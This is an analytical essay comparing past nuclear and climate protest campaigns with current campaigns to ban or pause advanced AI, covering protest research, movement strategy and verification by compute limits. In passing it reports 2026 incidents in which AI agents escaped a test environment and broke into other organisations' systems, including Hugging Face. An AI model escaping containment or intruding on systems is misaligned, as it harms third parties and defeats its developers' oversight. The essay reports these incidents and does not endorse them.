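| Test ban | End all nuclear tests | Petitions, rallies | US, Soviet and British governments; US Senate | 1963 ban on all but underground tests | 6 | Won a treaty, then lost public attention | More underground testing | Moderate |
| US freeze | Both superpowers stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons | Petitions, local votes | US and Soviet governments | Earlier arms talks; fewer MX missiles | About 2 for the talks | Gained members and bargaining power | A deal that saved the MX | Moderate for the talks, weak for later treaties |
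| Nuclear abolition | Disarm Britain; clear Europe of missiles; ban all nuclear weapons | Marches, some blockades, diplomacy | The states that own the weapons | 1987 missile treaty; 2017 treaty without nuclear-armed states | 8 and 10 | Labour's moderates lost ground | Labour votes in 1983 | Moderate for Reagan's zero offer, weak for the rest |
| German nuclear power | Close every reactor | Site occupations, lawsuits, elections | Federal parliament | 2002 law on a gradual exit, then full closure | 27, then 48 | Lost the option of keeping the newest reactors | More air pollution and CO2 | Fairly strong |
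| 1.5 °C | A lower warming limit | Diplomacy | Nearly all governments | An aspiration in the Paris Agreement | 6 | Kept 2 °C, in stronger wording | A missed target | Strong for net-zero dates, weak for emissions |
| Fossil fuels | Sell all holdings; stop new extraction | Petitions, sit-ins | Investors; governments | Refusal of Keystone XL; bans by small producers | 4 for Keystone XL | Milder financial arguments got more coverage | Laws against divestment | Fairly strong for Keystone XL, weak for the rest |
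| Road-blocking groups | From net zero by 2025 to a speed limit | Blockades, vandalism | One national government | Britain's climate emergency motion | Under 1 | Mixed | Harsher protest laws, prison | Moderate for the motion, weak for legislation |

Only the German campaign obtained its whole demand, and it took by far the longest. The others mostly won measures that required officials to give up little. Kennedy kept underground testing, and France was producing very little oil when it banned exploration. Sometimes officials had begun preparing the measure before the protests. British ministers, for example, announced a review of the country's emissions target a year before Extinction Rebellion's blockades in London.

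The evidence that protest changed an outcome is strongest for small decisions. It is fairly easy to argue that Obama would have approved one pipeline if nobody had protested against it, but an arms reduction treaty or a fall in emissions has many more possible causes.

Moderates did better when they could hold a position separate from the movement's demand. During the freeze campaign, members of Congress could press Reagan for arms talks without endorsing a freeze. Labour's moderates had to campaign for unilateral disarmament in 1983 because it was in their party's manifesto, so they could hardly benefit from seeming moderate by comparison.

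### Gamson's 53 challenging groups

The sociologist William Gamson studied a broader set of campaigns in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He took a random sample of 53 groups that had challenged powerful opponents in the United States between 1800 and 1945, including trade unions, reform societies and revolutionary parties. He counted a group as having won "acceptance" if its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate representative, for example by negotiating with it, and "new advantages" if the people it spoke for got some of what it wanted. Twenty groups won both, 22 won neither and 11 won only one.

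Sixteen groups wanted to displace their opponents, for example by overthrowing the government. Two of these won acceptance and one won new advantages. Of the other 37 groups, 23 won acceptance and 25 won new advantages.

A movement can make a maximal demand without trying to displace its opponent. The freeze would have left both superpowers with their governments and their existing arsenals. A demand to close an industry comes closer to displacement, although German utilities could lose their reactors and still sell electricity from other sources. Gamson also found that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and a single demand can be very large, as the freeze was.

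Giugni (2008), in *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements*, considers Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis of Gamson's data the strongest threat to Gamson's findings. Goldstone found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on its success, and argued that national crises mattered more. Reanalyses by Steedly and Foley in 1979, and by Frey, Dietz and Kalof in 1992, supported Gamson's view that groups largely determined their own results. Both again found that groups did better if they avoided internal splits and did not try to displace their opponents. The result on displacement has therefore held up better than most of the others.

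The finding about splits suggests that arguing over a maximal demand could harm a movement, but it concerns divisions within one group. Separate organisations with different demands may not suffer in the same way.

### Protest, public opinion and political allies

*Useless Protest?* (Giugni 2007) tests whether policy changed after periods of heavy protest. Giugni counted American environmental, antinuclear and peace protests from 1975 to 1995, using the Sunday and Monday editions of the New York Times. He then looked at how environmental spending, nuclear power and defence's share of federal spending had changed a year later.

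Protest alone never preceded a change in the direction the movement wanted. Nor did he find an indirect effect, in which protest first wins over the public or politicians, who then change policy. He did find some effect when protest coincided with outside support:

- The Environmental Protection Agency's share of the federal budget tended to rise after years when environmental protest coincided with supportive statements by politicians.
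- Nuclear power's share of electricity tended to grow more slowly or fall after years when antinuclear protest coincided with public opposition to new plants.
- Peace protests had no such effect, and defence spending tended to rise after them.

Giugni suggests that governments have less freedom in foreign policy because other countries constrain them. This fits the freeze, which no American president could have carried out alone.

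The results also give little support to moderate tactics. When Giugni tested campaign donations or the membership of large organisations instead of protest, he found no effect on policy either, though growing membership preceded more supportive statements by politicians.

The study has serious limits. It relies on 15 to 20 yearly figures for each comparison and does not control for other causes. Giugni argues that adding controls would probably weaken the effects further, but this may not be true of the peace movement, because Reagan's military build-up both raised spending and provoked protest, which could hide any restraint the protesters achieved. Defence spending is also a poor measure of success for a campaign about nuclear weapons, since a halt to testing would barely change the total. A year is too short for most decisions about reactors to affect electricity output.

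Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, allowed more time: five years for nuclear power and two for the other policies. They compared 30 periods of unusually heavy or light protest in the United States, Italy and Switzerland. The following counts are based on their data.

| Movement | Policy changed after heavy protest | Policy changed after light protest |
|---|---|---|
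| Environmental | 3 of 4 periods | 0 of 5 |
| Antinuclear | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Peace | 1 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| Total | 5 of 14 | 6 of 16 |

Policy changed about as often after periods of little protest as after periods of frequent protest. Governments tend to cut military spending when international tension is low, which is also when people have less reason to march, so the figures for the peace movement are not evidence that protest backfired.

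Giugni and Yamasaki conclude that protest never produced change without outside help. That conclusion depends partly on how they defined help. In two of the three environmental successes, they recorded neither favourable opinion nor strong allies. But they counted opinion as favourable only above 63 percent, and 54 percent of the Swiss and 58 percent of Americans wanted more environmental spending in those periods. The protesters had majority support, so the conclusion is more convincing than their coding suggests. The evidence on allies is weaker, because they recorded allies as absent in one analysis of the 1986 Italian antinuclear protests and present in another.

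At least one study found protest more effective. The University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004) describes a conference paper by Jon Agnone, then a doctoral student, on 406 environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994. He found that protest did more to get such laws passed than working inside the political system. The findings may differ because the researchers measured different things, since Congress can pass a law in response to protest and give it little money.

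The events that provoke a movement can also change policy by themselves, as a review of Giugni's 2004 book, *Social Protest and Policy Change*, points out. This is a problem for all these studies as well as for the single cases.

### Harrison's estimates for restraint on technology

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to use evidence to do the most good, Charlie Harrison estimated how much protest influenced particular decisions. He counted public advocacy as protest, as well as demonstrations.

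| Outcome | Estimated influence, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Changes to Britain's climate policy in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment related to reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to approving genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's shift towards arms control | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, another sunlight-reflection experiment | 10–30 |
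| First national bans on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| The arms treaties that followed Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's nuclear disarmament | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1–15 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Each figure is the chance of the outcome with the protests minus its chance without them. An estimate of 20 percentage points for Germany could mean that protest raised the chance of a phase-out from 40 to 60 percent, or from 75 to 95 percent. It does not mean that protesters deserve a fifth of the credit. The ranges are Harrison's judgements after two to four hours of research on most cases, and he says he may have missed important historical factors.

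Harrison originally measured the protests' influence by subtracting the chance that an event would have happened without them from 100 percent. One reader objected that an event that happened was not necessarily certain to happen. If protests raised its chance from 50 to 70 percent, their influence was 20 points, but the original method would give 50. Harrison accepted the point and changed his definition. Other readers said that he had neglected differences between political systems, or disputed what the cases imply for protests about AI. Harrison disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests.

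His estimate for Britain is the hardest to defend, because ministers had formally requested advice on a stricter target six months before the protests of April 2019. In the text he makes the narrower claim that the group probably brought the net-zero commitment forward by one to three years. The German estimate may be too low if it covers the whole movement since the 1970s, because without that movement Merkel would have had no earlier phase-out law to restore. His figures for Reagan are more plausible, because he gives protest more influence over the president's change of approach than over the treaties, which also required a willing Soviet leader.

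### The campaigns that nobody studies

Harrison looked for cases in which protest might have mattered, so his list cannot show how often protest fails. Historians have a similar bias because they tend to write about campaigns that grew large. Many histories mention Mobilization for Survival's plan for a unilateral American moratorium mainly because Forsberg's bilateral freeze replaced it.

In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, the sociologist Doug McAdam describes a study he and Hilary Boudet designed to avoid this bias. They examined 20 American communities where companies had proposed energy projects with significant environmental risks, whether or not anyone had protested. Only one produced an opposition movement, which was small and short-lived. In nearly a third, people came to welcome the project for the jobs it would bring. A researcher who studied only the community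 that resisted would have concluded that risky projects provoke protest.

Nuclear policy has followed a similar pattern. David Meyer, who studies protest movements, notes that experts decide it most of the time, while committed peace activists fail to interest the wider public. The test ban and freeze campaigns took place in the exceptional periods when the public did take an interest.

The bias can also hide successes. A reader of Harrison's post pointed out that when protesters stop a technology early, people may later assume it would have failed anyway. But small failures are probably much more common than forgotten victories. Estimating how often maximal demands succeed would require listing every call for a ban in some period and following each one, including those that attracted a few dozen supporters, and none of these studies did that.

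### Conditions for winning something, and their exceptions

Five conditions recur in the cases where campaigners won something. The cases are few and there is no comparable set of failures, so these conditions are patterns to look for and have not been tested as causes.

Most campaigns won a part of their demand that officials could separate from the rest, such as a ban on atmospheric tests or on one class of missile. Germany is the exception, because in 2011 parliament set closing dates for all of its reactors when it could have closed only the oldest.

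A demand was also more likely to succeed if one official or legislature could grant it. Campaigners against Keystone XL needed only the president to refuse a permit. The 1.5 °C limit needed the consent of nearly every government, and it got into the Paris Agreement largely because the wording required little of each one.

An allied party can take a movement's demand into government, as the German Greens did. But Reagan signed the 1987 missile treaty four years after voters in Britain and West Germany had rejected the parties closest to the protesters. In Italy, almost every party supported nuclear power before the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Most then turned against it, and a referendum the following year led to a moratorium.

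Accidents and war scares drew people into most of the movements. These events matter more when a movement is ready to use them, which is one reason Fukushima changed policy in Germany but not in Britain. But no new disaster preceded the 2017 nuclear ban treaty. Harrison also found no harmful accident behind Europe's turn against genetically modified crops, although unrelated news about mad cow disease and a cloned sheep unsettled the public. Policy can also change years after an accident. Swiss voters approved a ten-year nuclear moratorium in 1990, four years after Chernobyl and after protest had declined.

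Governments also give something up more readily when a substitute is available. The superpowers could move their tests underground, and Germany could burn coal and import electricity. By the mid-1980s the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from replacements for CFCs, and it supported the 1987 treaty that restricted CFCs. The testing moratorium of 1958 is an exception, because weapons designers had no comparable substitute for a full-scale test. It lasted less than three years, so a substitute may matter more for keeping a ban than for getting one.

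## How advocates and critics of an AI ban use these precedents

People who want to ban advanced AI often cite the nuclear and climate campaigns, and so do people who think asking for a ban is a mistake. The proposals they argue about differ in what they would stop and for how long.

### What the campaigns ask for

The first widely noticed demand came in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major laboratory paused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, wrote in TIME that he had not signed because the letter was "asking for too little". Later demands have no fixed end date. The table lists the main ones from strongest to weakest.

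| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Draft international agreement, November 2025 | Large training runs everywhere, and research towards superintelligence | When development no longer carries catastrophic risks, possibly after decades |
| PauseAI's proposal, February 2025 wording | Training of "the most powerful general AI systems" | When people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
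| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet, since the letter asks for the means to slow down | Not applicable |

The draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover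 new models on the scale of some that people already use, though people could keep using the existing ones. Nobody could keep more than about $500,000 worth of advanced AI chips outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and offer it as an end goal that governments could reach in stages.

PauseAI, a confederation of campaign groups, wants individual countries to pause immediately and a treaty to make the pause global. In October 2024 its proposed pause still covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4" (PauseAI, 2024). Four months later it had replaced this wording with "the most powerful general AI systems" (PauseAI, 2025), which won't go out of date but is much vaguer.

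The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is vaguer still, since it names no threshold or means of enforcement. That vagueness probably helped it attract signatures from people who agree on little else. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Trump ally Steve Bannon beside Hinton, a pioneer of the field. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, adds Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Glenn Beck, whose thriller presented the Overton window as a conspiracy.

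### Who is radical and who is moderate

PauseAI, the draft agreement's supporters and those who signed the 2025 statement form the radical flank if groups are judged by their demands. Their moderate allies want companies to publish safety plans, report incidents, protect whistleblowers or submit to outside testing. Haines, however, counts a group as radical only if outsiders think its aims illegitimate, and a demand that a former national security adviser has signed is hard to dismiss as illegitimate.

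Pull the Plug, a British group, is radical mainly in its tactics. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, also co-founded the group, which wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes its members interrupting a London dinner for technology executives in autumn 2026. The group had about 300 members by then. Other AI campaigns have rejected direct action, so most ban advocacy resembles the nuclear freeze more than Just Stop Oil in its methods.

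### The case for asking openly

Charlie Harrison's survey of past restraint on technology gives advocates cautious support, because he finds that protest probably had some influence on most of the decisions he examined. *Effective AI Outreach*, a post on an effective altruism forum, makes a stronger claim, crediting public pressure with the 1963 test ban and the 1987 missile treaty. It also lists Extinction Rebellion and Fridays for Future among the movements that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement, but both began in 2018. Social Change Lab made a similar mistake in Waging Nonviolence (2025), saying that activists forced San Francisco to ban facial recognition after Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams. The city passed its ban in May 2019, about eight months before the arrest.

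Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, uses more recent history in *Overton window shift amnesia* to argue that people forget how extreme an idea once seemed to them. She remembers adults around her in 2000 who thought civil unions should satisfy gay couples, and who now believe they always supported gay marriage. When she began organising, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was close to impossible and that extinction was too "weird" a subject for a mass movement. About three years later, in June 2026, the former presidential candidate Mitt Romney called the risk of extinction from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". The same week, the White House used export controls to cut off access to Claude Fable, a leading model from the AI company Anthropic. Elmore calls this a partial pause.

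Gay marriage is a useful addition to the seven cases because campaigners were offered a partial measure, civil unions, and went on to win the full demand. Elmore gives good evidence that prominent people's opinions on AI have changed, but doesn't show that calls for a pause changed them. AI systems also became far more capable in those three years, which could have alarmed Romney without any campaign. The export control isn't much of a pause either, since it limits who can use a model but doesn't stop the company from training another.

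PauseAI says in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the capacity to turn a sudden opportunity into political change "has to exist before the window opens". Germany's history supports this, since it already had an anti-nuclear movement and a Green party when the Fukushima disaster led it to phase out nuclear power completely.

Events in 2026 tested this idea on a small scale. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups then doubled to about 100 a week, according to Formosa Deportiva. They reached 681 in the week in September when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI was already in place to take in these volunteers,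 but it is still very small. It had groups in 17 countries, and before the summer it expected to run out of money in October.

### The case against a popular movement

Two weeks before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht urged AI safety funders to keep away from mass campaigning. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, accepts that the public favours regulation. He thinks an organised movement would waste that support, for several reasons:

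- Useful policies change as the technology does, but movements commit to specific demands and treat a change as betrayal. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level would now be stuck with an unworkable demand.
- Members can't see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths.
- Worries about jobs, the environment or large technology companies are more popular than worries about extinction, and could take the movement over.
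- If wealthy funders create a movement, politicians may dismiss even the spontaneous support for regulation as manufactured.

The last point draws on the US Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht credits the result to public opposition voiced by Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, which he says worked because senators believed it was genuine. He adds that PauseAI played little part.

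Leicht accepts that a radical flank of vocal activists can help moderates, but only if outsiders can tell the two apart. The Austrian experiment on climate groups supports this, since moderates there gained only when they distanced themselves from the radicals. Leicht thinks outsiders are unlikely to see the difference when the same donors fund both. He instead proposes narrow organisations with their own constituencies, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against sexual abuse imagery of children.

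Some later events fit his warning. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), AI safety organisations have sponsored social media posts and run an eight-week fellowship that required online creators to devote 60 percent of their content to AI's effects on society. An anonymous donor from the AI industry backs Pull the Plug. Opponents can cite these facts to argue that the movement is artificial.

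His claim about demands has held up less well. He wrote that the movement had no single goal as ambitious as Brexit, which had united people with very different motives. About seven weeks later, the Statement on Superintelligence proposed one. By then PauseAI had also dropped the reference to GPT-4 from its demand, which shows that a campaign can revise what it asks for. But with such broad wording, someone would still have to choose a technical threshold, and supporters might divide over it.

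Lurken responds to the risk of capture by arguing that present harms and future catastrophes "don't have to be played out against each other". The London march that her group organised with PauseAI in February 2026 shows both the appeal and the difficulty of combining them. About 300 people came, with concerns ranging from art to labour and extinction, and one musician told Transformer that he wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses of AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder, offers a more practical reply. It suggests that the public should make the issue impossible for politicians to ignore and leave experts to draft the rules. The freeze campaign tried a similar approach and lost control of its wording within two years.

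### Arguments about the Overton window

Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, has criticised AI safety advocates for relying too much on the idea that extreme proposals shift the Overton window, the range of policies considered acceptable. He argues that officials have little time and judge proposals partly by who else finds them credible, so a radical proposal can make the people who propose it and their allies look unreasonable. He thinks the most effective people in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and make the next request smaller. He says he knows of little systematic evidence for either view.

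A supporter of a ban can reply that small wins don't always lead to larger ones. For decades after the 1963 treaty, a complete test ban was no easier to get, because the treaty had removed the fallout that alarmed people. The supporter can also reply that Levin's objection applies mainly to people who call for a ban in order to get something else. Scher and colleagues want a halt because they expect superintelligence to be catastrophic, and a licensing law would not remove that reason.

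The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen points out that a new middle position can also make a sensible one look radical by contrast. The build-down may have done this to the nuclear freeze in 1983, by giving members of Congress a way to support arms control without endorsing a halt. *Pacing the Frontier* could have the same effect on calls for a ban. Its supporters might answer that politicians who won't endorse a ban can at least endorse this, and that any later slowdown would need the same means of checking what laboratories are doing.

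### Direct action and violence

Critics worry most about guilt by association when activists break the law or threaten people. In November 2025 Stop AI, a group that had blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, announced that it had expelled a member. The group said he had assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence, and that it had warned the police he might endanger AI developers. OpenAI locked down its offices that week after a reported threat. Stop AI restated its commitment to nonviolence.

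A group can do little more to distance itself from a threat than expel a member and go to the police. Outsiders may not notice, since few people could explain the difference between Stop AI, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, so a group that only petitions for a treaty may be blamed for the actions of people it has never met.

### What researchers have measured

Most studies of AI messages compare descriptions of harm. In March 2026, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. Reading about environmental damage increased people's willingness to act the most, according to a LessWrong post about the trial.

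| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score is exactly 100, so the scale probably ranks the harms against each other, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14 percent of readers would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

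An earlier study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) by Trippenbach and colleagues, reached a similar result. It tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children worked best and those about extinction worst. The researchers work for campaign and policy organisations, so they have a practical interest in which messages work, but no obvious reason to prefer this result.

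Protest against data centres fits these findings. According to the LessWrong post, more than 800 American community groups oppose them, and a petition with about 1,800 signatures stopped one project in a small Pennsylvania town. These residents mostly object to noise and to water and electricity bills, and a local authority can grant what they want. The comparison with a march about extinction is uneven because a local council cannot ban superintelligence.

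Warnings about extinction can be useful to campaigners. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about AI as a threat to human survival raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms, according to the LessWrong post. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended a talk at Harvard and found that their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. The respondents had chosen to attend, and the survey had no comparison group. Warnings about extinction may also persuade legislators in private meetings, even if they don't draw crowds. The campaign organisation ControlAI talks about extinction and, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*, says that more than 100 British parliamentarians support its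 calls for stronger safeguards.

The order of the arguments may also matter. The opinion research firm Engagious held focus groups with American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found that a case for safety guardrails appealed to both groups when it began with present problems, moved on to the Hugging Face attack and ended with catastrophe. The firm asked for reactions to messages and did not run a controlled trial. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people in which stories about individual victims raised concern more than statistics did.

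None of these studies measures a radical flank effect. Social Change Lab's Manifund funding application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposed to vary the harm that people read about, such as job losses, surveillance or extinction, not what campaigners demand. The trials can help campaigners decide which harms to emphasize, but they have little bearing on whether to demand a ban.

### Moderate measures and ban advocacy since 2025

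Ban advocacy grew quickly after the middle of 2025, and moderates won some of what they wanted over roughly the same period.

| Date | Laws and official decisions | Ban advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI laws | A few dozen people attend a PauseAI protest in London |
| September 2025 | California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appears |
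| October–November 2025 | | Statement on Superintelligence; draft international agreement |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a similar law | |
| February 2026 | | About 300 people march in London |
| June–July 2026 | White House restricts access to Claude Fable | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| September 2026 | Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord | PauseAI gets 681 volunteers in one week |

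The timing makes it hard to credit the ban campaign with the state laws. California's governor signed his state's law three weeks before the Statement on Superintelligence was published, and New York's legislature had passed its bill in June. A different large demand, a stricter bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, may have helped in California. The governor vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener then drew on their report for the narrower bill that became law. Because the same legislator proposed both bills, the first looks more like an opening bid than an example of a radical flank effect.

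The influence of ban advocacy in 2026 is hard to isolate because the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's warning brought volunteers to PauseAI and also gave officials and companies their own reasons to act. The accord, which AP described as an agreement to "self-police", commits the companies to internal controls and an outside auditor but has no legal force. Formosa Deportiva notes that Trump chose this course despite widespread demands for federal and international rules, some of them from the companies.

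A critic could say the accord shows that ban advocacy is failing, since the federal government chose one of the weakest measures available just as the campaign was growing fastest. An advocate could say the accord would not have happened without public alarm, or could call the accord co-optation. The dates fit all three readings, and choosing between them would require evidence from inside the White House and the companies, like the evidence historians found in Reagan's papers decades after the nuclear freeze campaign.

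## Where the comparison with an AI ban fails and where it holds

Both sides of the argument about an AI ban assume that AI is similar enough to nuclear weapons or fossil fuels for past campaigns to be a guide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and lists the usual objections. AI has many civilian uses, is digital and hard to detect, comes largely from private developers, changes quickly, and poses risks that experts dispute. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because knowing why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is helpful. Some of these differences matter much more than others, and a few strengthen the case for a ban.

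### Evidence of harm

In 1957 opponents of nuclear testing could point to Hiroshima, a dead Japanese fisherman and strontium-90 in milk. People who want to ban AI because it might cause human extinction rely on a forecast. This puts them at a serious disadvantage, since accidents, war scares or measurable harm drew people into most of the earlier movements.

A closer nuclear precedent is the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb might be possible but nobody had built one. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their research secret. Hatz cites a study by Katja Grace, who judged that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best. After Hiroshima, governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive. One was the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international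 body control of all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Visible harm made governments willing to consider more proposals, but it wasn't enough to produce an agreement.

The incidents of 2026 supply some of the missing evidence about AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts how agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems. These break-ins show that AI systems can act outside the limits their developers intended, but not that a system could kill everyone, or would try to. The public seems to make the same distinction. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, but only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more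 data centers*).

The test ban suggests how governments might respond to such incidents. In 1963 they stopped the explosions that spread fallout and continued testing underground. Similarly, they could require developers to isolate AI agents more strictly during tests, which could prevent break-ins while developers kept building more capable systems. The incidents therefore raise the chances of partial measures more than the chances of a ban.

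### Scientific agreement

In 2021 the UN's climate panel called it "unequivocal" that people had warmed the planet. AI researchers agree on much less. The online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in early October 2026, and Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results:

- Nearly 40 percent wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems.
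- About 49 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29 percent expected it to be bad.
- About 30 percent found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible.

The sample was small, but a larger survey in 2023 also found widespread concern without agreement. Scher and colleagues report that 38 percent of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

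Climate scientists agree about a process they can measure, whereas AI researchers disagree about the chance of something that has never happened. Someone who expects a good outcome could still support a ban because they see a 10 percent chance of extinction. But the disagreement lets officials choose the experts they prefer. It also means that campaigners have no official body to give them a date, as the IPCC did with 2050.

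A campaign can succeed despite this disadvantage. The test ban campaign won a treaty even though the Atomic Energy Commission had denied that fallout harmed anyone.

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than those of most researchers. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that such fears led governments to accept intrusive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and assumes that governments negotiating an AI limit would be about as frightened. The US government is not that frightened at present, since Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

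### What people would give up

Consumers have no use for warheads, and power companies can replace coal with wind and solar, but nothing could fully replace the more capable general AI that a ban would prohibit. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would permit specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, but they concede that the world would still lose some benefits. Finke assumes that governments would expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially for a long time. If they did, each would have a growing reason to leave the agreement.

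Voters might object to an AI ban less than governments would. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI in September 2026, but The Pulse of NH reports that 57 percent thought AI was bad for society. They were almost evenly divided on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

A ban on future systems would also take away nothing that people already use, whereas Germany closed working reactors. The main losses would be things like undiscovered medicines, which would be as hard to blame on the ban as deaths from coal pollution were to blame on the nuclear phase-out. A ban could therefore be easier to pass than it should be, given these losses. This objection is strongest against a pause on all general AI, and weaker against a ban on superintelligence under which developers could still improve ordinary systems.

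### Companies instead of arsenals

Nuclear disarmament campaigners had to persuade governments to give up their own weapons. AI campaigners want governments to restrict private companies, which cannot veto a law. This is more like closing Germany's reactors. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would let the US government dissolve a company that broke it and imprison individuals for up to 20 years, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*.

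The bill would also halt development of systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a new federal department could review their safety. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill was still in committee after Democrats won both houses of Congress that November. While Trump opposes it, the bill would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to become law.

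AI companies have investors who would lose money under a ban and can pay for lobbying. Governments may also defend the companies as national assets. Hendrix quotes Trump as saying, "whoever wins AI, wins", so campaigners have to address the strategic argument even though the developers are private.

A national ban would achieve less for AI than it did for nuclear power. Closing a German reactor removed the risk of that reactor melting down, even if France kept its own running. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Private ownership makes a national ban easier to enact, but the ban is worth much less until other countries join. The German phase-out and the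 defeat of Keystone XL are therefore misleadingly encouraging precedents.

### A computing limit that loosens every year

Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can count missiles. Verifying a limit on AI would be similar in one respect, because developers train the largest models on thousands of expensive chips from a few manufacturers. Scher and colleagues propose finding these chips, moving them to monitored facilities and checking what people use them for.

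The difficulty is that the amount of computing that matters keeps changing. As developers improve their algorithms, they need fewer operations to reach the same level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite research that puts the historical fall at a factor of three each year. Over three years the fall is:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

The table applies this to their proposed limit of 10^24 operations for a training run.

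| Years after the limit begins | Operations needed to match a 10^24 run from year 0 | Operations needed in year 0 to match what the limit now allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^25 |

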